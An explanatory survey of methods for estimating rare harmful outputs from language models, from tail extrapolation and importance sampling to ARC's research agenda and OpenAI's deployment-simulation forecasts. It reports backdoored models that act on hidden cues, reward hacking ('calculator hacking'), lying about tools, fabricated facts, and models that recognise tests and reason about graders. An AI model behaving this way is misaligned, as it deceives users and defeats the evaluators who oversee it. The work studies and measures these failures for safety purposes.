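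The unseen prompts were also similar to those in the evaluation set. Angell and colleagues describe a random split of all the rewrites and do not mention keeping rewrites of the same request together. With 25 rewrites per request, a random split would put about seven or eight of them in the evaluation set. The chance that all 25 would land on the same side is about one in 7,500, so almost every request in the deployment set would also have appeared in the evaluation set with different wording.

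The experiment therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests, but not about new requests. To test forecasts about new requests, the experimenters could have put all the rewrites of some requests in the evaluation set and all the rewrites of the others in the deployment set. Angell and colleagues suggest that their risk estimates could improve the Gumbel-tail method, which would remove its dependence on fixed sentences, but they did not try this.

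### Training a model to be easier to forecast

If a model's risk on common prompts contains little information about its risk on rare ones, no forecast from common prompts alone can be accurate, even with a better curve. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment risks, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

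Their main test on language models was a game in which the system prompt contains a password that the model must not reveal. They built the prompt sets so that the ordinary forecast would usually fail. A highly effective type of attack made up 0.32% of the prompts, so it was usually absent from the 44 evaluation prompts but present among the 891 deployment prompts. On passwords that the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model only to lower its risk.

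Rewarding accurate forecasts can also make a model more dangerous, because a forecast of high risk becomes accurate if the model's behavior gets worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard and with a fixed split of the prompts, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method blocks the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk score.

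A model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model might have leaked the password later. To check, the experimenters sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

The gains were smaller on real prompts. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. The training also needs large sets of prompts resembling those in deployment, so it doesn't help with kinds of attack nobody has thought of.

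### Sampling further into the tail

Another way to avoid relying on a straight line is to generate riskier prompts and measure them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in stages in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They draw a batch of prompts, keep the share with the most severe responses, make small random changes to those prompts to create a new batch, and repeat. Each new batch follows the original prompt distribution, restricted to prompts whose responses exceed the latest severity cutoff.

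The tester estimates the probability of the most severe behaviour by multiplying the shares from each stage. If the tester keeps the top 10% three times and then finds that 30% of the last batch passes the threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. The method doesn't assume a shape for the curve between stages, because the tester measures each stage. But this method, too, can miss a rare kind of prompt if the small changes never lead to it.

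Eshra and colleagues applied the method to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 prompts per estimate. They studied extremely long answers and, on the ten open models, endless repetition. The degree of either is easier to measure than the degree of harm. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into strings of tokens, so their distribution is explicit but unlike that of real users' prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as rates in deployment. By contrast, the Gumbel-tail method can use real prompts and doesn't require the tester to provoke severe failures. Schwarzer and Niekum note that provoking them could be dangerous even during a test.

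## Searching the space of prompts and reading model internals

Forecasts based on the riskiest test prompts can miss a failure that no test prompt comes close to causing. Testers with access to a model's parameters can estimate the probability of such a failure in two other ways. They can use the model's internal computations to search for prompts that cause the failure, then calculate how likely those prompts are. Or they can skip the search and use only the numbers the model computes on ordinary prompts.

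In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared both approaches on events whose probabilities they had measured. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making advanced AI systems behave as intended.

### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton call their problem low probability estimation. The tester has a model M, an exact procedure D for generating random prompts, and a yes-or-no property of the output. The task is to estimate how often the output has that property, even if this happens too rarely for direct sampling to detect.

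The event is very simple. The model reads a prompt x and outputs only its highest-scoring token, and the event occurs when that token is a chosen target t.

probability of the event = P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D

Each prompt therefore either produces the target token or doesn't, and only the choice of prompt is random. Angell and colleagues instead fixed the prompt and estimated how often the model's randomly sampled answers would be harmful.

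Wu and Hilton wrote eight recipes for generating prompts of 21 to 34 tokens. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, others produce English words, Spanish text or fragments of Python code, and one puts random capital letters after "He screamed" or "She screamed". Apart from some fixed parts, the recipes draw every token independently, so the prompts are mostly gibberish.

The models had one, two or four layers, where a layer is one round of the processing that a language model repeats. They were small enough that each could be run on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random prompts from each recipe. Wu and Hilton treated the share of prompts that produced a token as that token's true probability. For nearly every combination of model and recipe, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

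Each estimation method then had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that budget, direct sampling would find a one-in-a-million token in about 6% of tests and a one-in-a-billion token in fewer than one test in 10,000.

### Two searches for rare prompts

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to prompts instead of answers. They draw each prompt x from an altered distribution q and weight each success by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the prompt's original probability.

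The first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, alters each position in the prompt separately. It uses the model's gradient, which measures how an output changes as the input changes, to estimate how much each possible token v in position i would raise the target's score. The average effect is sᵢ(v), and the new probability of the token is:

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) × e^(sᵢ(v)/T)

A smaller T concentrates the search on the most helpful tokens. Each token's effect depends on the rest of the prompt, so the program has to refine the effects gradually. It draws 256 prompts from the original recipe, calculates the effects, adjusts the distribution, and draws 256 more, repeating the process for 256 rounds. The final estimate is the average over all rounds.

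This method works poorly when tokens matter only in combination. Suppose the last two tokens are each equally likely to be any of 1,000 words, and the model outputs the target only when they match. On average, no word in either position makes the target more likely, so at first the effects can't guide the search.

The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, scores the whole prompt by the target token's score, M_t(x).

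q(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(M_t(x)/T)

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because turning it into probabilities would require a sum over every possible prompt. The program instead takes a random walk through the prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each prompt, in the long run, with a frequency proportional to q(x). Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and used the next 2,048.

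The target's score can rise long before the target becomes the top token, so it guides the walk in a way that a yes-or-no grader doesn't. The step that proposes replacements comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for writing jailbreaks. Wu and Hilton point out that any attack method can become an estimator this way, as long as the tester can calculate p(x)/q(x). But if the search never finds a prompt that produces the target, the estimate is zero.

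### Recombining activations

Quadratic logit decomposition avoids this problem because it doesn't need a prompt that produces the target. Before these models output a token, they reduce the prompt to 512 numbers, called the final activations. A fixed calculation turns these into a score for every token. The target gets the highest score when the activations fall within a certain region of a 512-dimensional space, and the method estimates how often this happens.

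The method first runs the model on 65,536 ordinary prompts and records the activations. It rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. It then finds the point in the target's region that is closest to the average activation, and splits each recorded activation into a part a, which lies along the line to that point, and a remainder b. Pairing every a with every b gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that fall in the target's region. Sorting the values of a lets the program count the activations in that region without going through every pair.

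Suppose the target wins only when a and b are both extreme, and each is extreme in one prompt out of 30,000. A sample of 65,536 prompts would contain about two extreme values of each, almost certainly in different prompts. Pairing every a with every b would give four or five successes among 4.3 billion combinations, or an estimate of about one in a billion.

This estimate is right only if a and b are independent, and removing correlation does not ensure that. For example, if a is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and b is always a², the two are uncorrelated even though a determines b. Pairing their values at random would produce combinations that never actually occur, such as a = 0 with b = 1.

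The method also works best when a and b contribute equally to the event. Wu and Hilton's formulas imply that estimating an idealised one-in-a-billion event requires about 32,000 samples if the contributions are equal and 100,000 if one part counts twice as much as the other. If only one part matters, pairing doesn't help and the method requires about a billion samples, as many as direct sampling.

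As a simple comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and used it to estimate how often the gap would close.

### Which estimates were closest

The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from the average squared error on a logarithmic scale. The first row shows the error when every token gets the same estimate, chosen to minimize that error. Direct sampling would do about as well, since it nearly always finds nothing.

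| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal distribution | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Both searches were more accurate than both methods that extrapolate from activations. The independent-token search was the most accurate on the one-layer model and the Metropolis–Hastings search on the four-layer model, while the two were about equally accurate on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which the independent-token search handles badly. The ranking of the methods also varied with the recipe. On Spanish text, even quadratic logit decomposition was more accurate than the Metropolis–Hastings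 search for the four-layer model.

These errors are lower than a developer could expect in practice. Wu and Hilton's main measure of error, the Itakura–Saito loss, is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is undefined when the estimate is zero, which happened often, so they replaced each estimate y with ay^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the error against the true probabilities of other tokens. An estimate of zero became b, which was a reasonable guess for a rare token. They made a similar adjustment for the errors in the table, but a developer studying a real rare failure could not do so, because they would not have the true probabilities it requires.

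### Splitting a rare event into levels

Adaptive multilevel splitting estimates a tiny probability in stages, as Eshra and colleagues did for severe responses. It gives every sample a score that reaches a final value when the event happens, then multiplies together the share of samples that pass each of a series of rising thresholds.

The tester might draw 1,000 samples and set the first threshold so that 10% of them pass. The program discards the rest, copies those that pass until there are 1,000 again, and makes random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold. It then sets a higher threshold that 10% of the new samples pass, and repeats. If reaching the ninth threshold means the event has happened, the event's estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

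In the ideal case, where the random moves make the copies independent again, this estimate has a relative error of about 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion samples to match that error. But the moves also take computation, and if they are too small, the copies stay close to the few survivors they came from.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used the method to measure how reliable image-recognition networks are. The method suits images well because a program can change every pixel slightly, whereas replacing even one word can change the meaning of a prompt. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that the method could be adapted to language models but would still have to find inputs that cause the event.

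Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, move through the model's activations instead of searching for prompts. They record activations for 65,536 prompts, rescale them, and approximate their distribution with an independent Student-t distribution for each coordinate, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. They then subtract the highest score of any other token from the target token's score, and the event happens when this difference reaches zero.

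They start with 2,000 recorded activations and set each threshold so that about 40% pass. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability therefore takes about 23 levels. At each level, every copy takes 900 random steps, and the slope of the fitted distribution steers it towards typical activations.

Some activations reached this way may not correspond to any prompt. The method also estimates the event's probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability under the recipe for prompts.

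### A different measure of error

Parulekar and Liu tested their method on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, but with a new loss function that doesn't require adjusting the estimates first. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is:

loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrating from p to p̂

The tiny constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. Multiplying the loss by p^(α−2) makes a tenfold error count about equally for common and rare tokens. Extra weight can also be added for the rarest tokens.

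If ε is negligible, an estimate that is ten times too low or ten times too high has a loss of about 3 when α is 1.5. When α is 2, the loss is 6.7 for the low estimate and 1.4 for the high one, as under the Itakura–Saito loss. These losses are averages across the eight recipes.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
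|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,000 | 860 |
| Multilevel splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,500 |

The two searches fell from first place to last, mainly because the new loss heavily penalises their estimates of zero instead of replacing them with a sensible guess. This penalty depends on ε, so how far behind they fall is partly arbitrary. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the original code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results.

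An estimate of zero is also less misleading than its loss suggests, because the tester can tell from it that the search failed. When an estimate is small but not zero, the tester can't tell from the number alone that it is 1,000 times too low.

Multilevel splitting usually performed best when α was 1.5, and quadratic logit decomposition always performed best when α was 2. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it does well when underestimates are penalized more heavily. Overestimating may be safer for a developer who fears missing a catastrophic failure.

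The near tie on the two-layer model comes from the hexadecimal prompts. Without them, multilevel splitting's average loss at α = 1.5 would be 19, compared with 52 for quadratic logit decomposition. The fitted distribution probably causes the trouble with these prompts. In a check of 12 hexadecimal targets, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low with the usual Student-t distribution, compared with 11 estimates with a normal distribution, which has thinner tails. The result can therefore depend heavily on an assumption about activations more extreme than any in the sample.

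The reference values for the true probabilities are uncertain too. Even 4.3 billion prompts would produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, which gives a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the least certain reference values, multilevel splitting no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition at α = 1.5. It still did better on rare targets with somewhat more reliable reference values.

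Multilevel splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as quadratic logit decomposition. For the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu's operation counts imply that one estimate takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on 7.6 million prompts. If a token's probability is one in a million, sampling that many prompts directly would find it about eight times, so multilevel splitting has a clear advantage only for rarer events. Multilevel splitting compares less badly on running time, taking about six times as long as the independent-token search.

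### When nobody can find an example

Methods based on activations would be more valuable if searching were hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt. SHA-256 scrambles any text into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that gives a chosen result, so a search for one particular output would fail. But the outputs behave as if random, so anyone can estimate the probability of that output as 1/2²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷, without running the model.

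A more worrying case is a model that behaves well in testing and misbehaves only when it encounters a certain cue. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who don't know the cue could try billions of prompts without producing it.

ARC proposes specifying a prompt distribution so broad that every prompt the model might receive after release has at least a tiny probability. Testers would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under this distribution. They would need to define catastrophe very strictly, because otherwise a harmless model's response to a strange prompt might count as catastrophic by accident.

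Quadratic logit decomposition would probably not solve this problem. If the cue activates a mechanism that was inactive for all 65,536 sampled prompts, the recorded activations may contain no trace of it, in which case recombining them won't help. Multilevel splitting starts from the same kind of sample and has the same weakness. An estimate would have to come from the model's parameters, which contain the mechanism even when it is inactive.

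Developers could also use such an estimate to make a model safer, by training the model to lower it. With importance sampling, this would mean finding prompts that cause the failure and training on them, which developers already do. A method that needed no such examples could reduce the probability of failures nobody had found.

### Whether good estimates are possible

David Matolcsi, who worked as a theoretical researcher at ARC for a little over a year, doubts that such a method can be built and calls the problem extremely hard and "potentially impossible" in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025). One example is to give ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with a particular threat. A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi doesn't see how to add up their probabilities. If the model can search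 the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

Sampling methods may be able to handle the first version of the example. Yang and colleagues solved a similar but much easier problem when they estimated the probability that a small model would write three chosen words in order. However, they needed samples in which the event happened, and ARC wants a method that works without them.

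Matolcsi's second objection is that some of the necessary information isn't in the model. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the rate is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on how people write, and studying the model alone may not reveal it.

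According to Matolcsi, ARC usually replies that its estimates only need to be as good as what the model has learned. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, its parameters should reflect this, and the method should use it. If it hasn't, ARC accepts that the estimate will be less accurate. A model that will act on a cue may also encode an estimate of how likely the cue is, and the method would only need to match that estimate.

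Matolcsi does not find this convincing. There is no reason to expect a model that misbehaves by accident to have an estimate of how often real prompts will make it do so. If the model is deliberately waiting for a cue, extracting its estimate looks no easier than extracting any other hidden belief. ARC has worked on that problem for years without solving it. Even after a year at ARC, Matolcsi was still unclear on what it means for a model to "know" something.

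A model could also respond to a cue that no test distribution can usefully include. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, gives the example of a model that produces harmful outputs only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody has factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but a random guess at a 1,024-bit factor would be right only about once in 10³⁰⁸ tries. Even a perfect estimate of the probability would be too small to cause concern or to train against. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but has not proposed a solution.

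He is more hopeful about using rough estimates only as a training signal, which wouldn't require accurate probabilities. But an unreliable estimate could fall during training while the true risk stayed the same. He also points out that Wu and Hilton's paper was a negative result for ARC's approach, since the method inspired by ARC's theory performed worse than importance sampling.

ARC recommended Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its research. In a 2026 overview, ARC said that its agenda had developed considerably since then and that the posts don't reflect much of what it now considers central.

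### Matching random sampling

The main change is a more precise goal, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. It is a conjecture that anything we can learn about a network's average output from random sampling can also be worked out from the network's structure, using no more compute.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation of its structure that is not much longer than its list of parameters. A program given this explanation should be able to estimate the network's average output under three conditions, where n is any number of samples.

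- It takes no longer than running the network on n random inputs, up to a constant factor.
- Its squared error is no larger than the variance of the output divided by n, which is the expected squared error from n random samples.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure instead of assuming that the inputs it has checked are typical.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example. Suppose there is a simple argument for expecting a network's average output to be 0, but a program runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic program would count only those 100 inputs as giving 1 and keep the estimate of 0 for all the others until it could explain why the network outputs 1.

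The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The full version therefore requires the program to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, and averages the error over them. In a more practical version, another program finds the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training does. The explanation might be too complex for a person to understand.

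ARC illustrates the potential benefit with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to detect it. A program that used this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, a method that matches sampling with 65,536 samples can be off by about 120 in a billion. An estimate of zero would meet that standard, and so would an estimate 100 times too high. ARC expects that a mechanistic method able to match sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. This expectation is central to the programme but remains unproven.

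ARC reports progress on mathematical problems such as estimating the size of the region where many random half-spaces overlap. Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues on wide networks with random parameters. Its methods estimate average outputs without running the network on samples, and can outperform sampling, including on some low-probability events. These results support ARC's approach better than the 2024 benchmark did. But the networks are untrained, and the most important failures would come from mechanisms that develop during training.

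### From single tokens to harmful answers

The language-model results above all concern one token from a model with at most four layers. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a developer worried about one token could block it. A harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and many answers can be harmful.

In principle, the event could be a grader's verdict on a full answer. Wu and Hilton suggest having the model write code and asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs. But a yes-or-no verdict would not guide their searches. Their activation method also relies on the target token occupying a simple region in a single set of activations, and a 300-token answer depends on 300 successive sets. Testers could instead target a compliant first word, but a model that starts to comply may still refuse.

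The prompts are also far simpler than real ones. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing more realistic prompts from another language model. Their activation method could work on these prompts without modification, but their search methods would need to be adapted. Even then, real prompts might differ from the generated ones.

Nobody knows how the methods would perform on much larger models. The typical error of the independent-token search rose from a factor of 4.4 in the one-layer model to 7.5 in the four-layer model, and that of quadratic logit decomposition rose from 7.1 to 9.3. The Metropolis–Hastings search improved slightly, but three tiny models are too few to establish a trend. Parulekar and Liu also say that their results may not hold at modern scale.

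Even checking the estimates for a deployed model would be hard. Repeating Wu and Hilton's reference measurement with 500-token answers would mean generating about two trillion tokens for each prompt distribution. If one answer in a billion were harmful, the sample would contain about four harmful answers. A grader that wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in a million would mix them with about 4,300 false alarms.

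## Replaying real conversations before release

A company that already runs a chatbot has records of what people ask it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use these records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They cut off real conversations just before one of the old model's answers, have the new model write that answer instead, and count the bad answers. The researchers work at OpenAI and tested the method, called deployment simulation, on the company's own models.

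Replaying real conversations is direct sampling, so it uses the same formulas and has the same difficulty with rare events. Its advantages are that the prompt distribution is realistic and that the developer can check the forecast after release.

### The five steps

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
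2. The candidate model writes the next answer to each of these openings, in an environment as close as possible to the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and uses the share of flagged answers as the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real answers from the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

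If the graders flag 25 of 100,000 replayed answers as hateful, for example, the forecast is 25 per 100,000 answers.

Fixing the graders in advance ensures that a change in grading can't cause a difference between forecast and outcome, but the graders may still be wrong. If a grader misses nine in ten harmful answers both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though both are a tenth of the true rate.

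### Four releases and twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The experiments used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered four models that reason before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate, or mishandling sensitive conversations, such as by encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

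Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler forecasts. The first assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The second uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. To convert scores on this set into rates, they fitted a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models. The second forecast is a fairly weak baseline because a line fitted to only three points may be unreliable.

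The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026, improved the replay after the model's release, and registered a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the team made the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after release but without knowing the outcomes.

### How close the forecasts came

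The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that gets this ordering right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 either way.

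The forecasts for individual categories differed more. These are seven of the twenty, in flagged answers per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
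| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly that lies about tools would triple, which no one could have predicted from the old rate. But it missed the rise in emotional reliance and forecast a fall in fabricated facts, which actually became more common. Five of the twenty forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

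A developer may care most about whether a problem will get better or worse. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. When Williams and colleagues included all categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes that large. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the predictions were correct "92 percent of the time", without mentioning the small number of cases or the restriction to large changes.

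With only 13 cases, the exact 95% intervals are wide, at 64% to 99.8% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for Challenging Prompts. Three of the cases concern extremism, where no model gave any unsafe answers to the Challenging Prompts, so that method predicted no change and was marked wrong. On the other ten cases, the simulation got 9 right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Including the smaller changes, the simulation got 20 of 27 directions right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

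### No clear win over last time's rate

The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would give better forecasts than the previous model's rates. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how probable it made the actual outcome of K flagged answers out of N. A lower score is better.

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N

They then averaged the difference in scores over the 20 categories. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. They therefore recalculated the average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the differences, and 66% of the combinations gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed one (p = 0.66). This result doesn't support the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the simulation is worse either.

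The scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so a few categories decided the result. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking hurt the simulation's average the most, and lying about tools helped it the most. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have had the better average. In the registered analysis, where p was 0.20, the simulation looked better because of an error in copying the old rate for fabricated facts. Williams and colleagues found and corrected the error after seeing the outcomes.

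They point out that the simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This is partly inevitable, since the old rate is a good estimate whenever little changes. The pattern is also of limited use before release, when nobody knows which rates will change substantially.

The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they had also corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before that correction, p was 0.006.

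### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model does arithmetic in the browser and passes it off as a web search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how training scores a model's work. The team knew of no other significant new form of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

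Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have found the behaviour before release. The old conversations did not need to contain the behaviour, because the new model produced it when writing new answers. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common and one the team already knew about.

For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations after release found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team had calculated that a kind occurring in 0.003% of answers would appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, and almost certainly at least ten times. Finding none therefore rules out new kinds above that rate, provided the audit catches every kind that appears ten times or more. Calculator hacking is the only evidence for that assumption.

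The method did much worse at forecasting the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The method predicted that the rate would fall 85% from GPT-5.2's, but it tripled. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of three.

An error like this can arise because the replay doesn't reproduce the live service faithfully, or because people's conversations have changed since the developer collected the openings. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would give the same rate as real use, apart from sampling noise.

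forecast/actual = (GPT-5.4 on old openings/GPT-5.4 on its own openings) × (GPT-5.4 on its own openings/actual)

The first ratio measures how much conversations have changed, and the second measures how good the replay is. Because the ratios multiply, the errors can cancel. For example, if the replay halves the rate and the old openings double it, the forecast is exactly right, but only by luck.

The replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was generating answers with different software from the live service's, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but that needs checking on another release.

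Changes in conversations may still matter. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes to the system prompt rather than to what people asked. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations, although they sampled theirs from a longer period.

### When a model recognises a test

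A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently. Let a be the share of test prompts that the model identifies as tests.

measured rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it classifies a conversation as real and 0.1% of the time when it classifies it as a test. If it classifies 99% of test prompts as tests, the measured rate is 0.11%. If it classifies 5% of real conversations as tests, the rate in real use is 0.96%, almost nine times the measured rate. Running more of the same tests doesn't reduce this error.

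Williams and colleagues tested how much replaying real conversations helps by giving complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed ones. For the traditional tests, which included coding tasks and mathematics questions, the figure was 98.9% to 100%. The model often recognised these by their format, such as a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

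The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, graded or monitored. They found explicit remarks about being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real answers, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of answers on two groups of such tests. "Metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer, occurred in 0.12% of real answers and 0.84% to 76% of test answers. On all three measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

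This is the method's clearest advantage over hand-written tests, but it rests partly on whatever reasoning the model wrote down. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces such reasoning through the training of an earlier model, o3. Explicit recognition of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training that included no alignment tasks. In one scenario that gave the model an incentive to falsify a log, later training cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

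A replay can also contain fewer surprises than real use, such as a tool failing or a file changing unexpectedly. A reply under a forum post of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that these surprises often make models start to suspect a test. With fewer of them, the model may suspect a test less often in the replay than after release.

### Simulating the tools

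Replaying a chat is fairly simple, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

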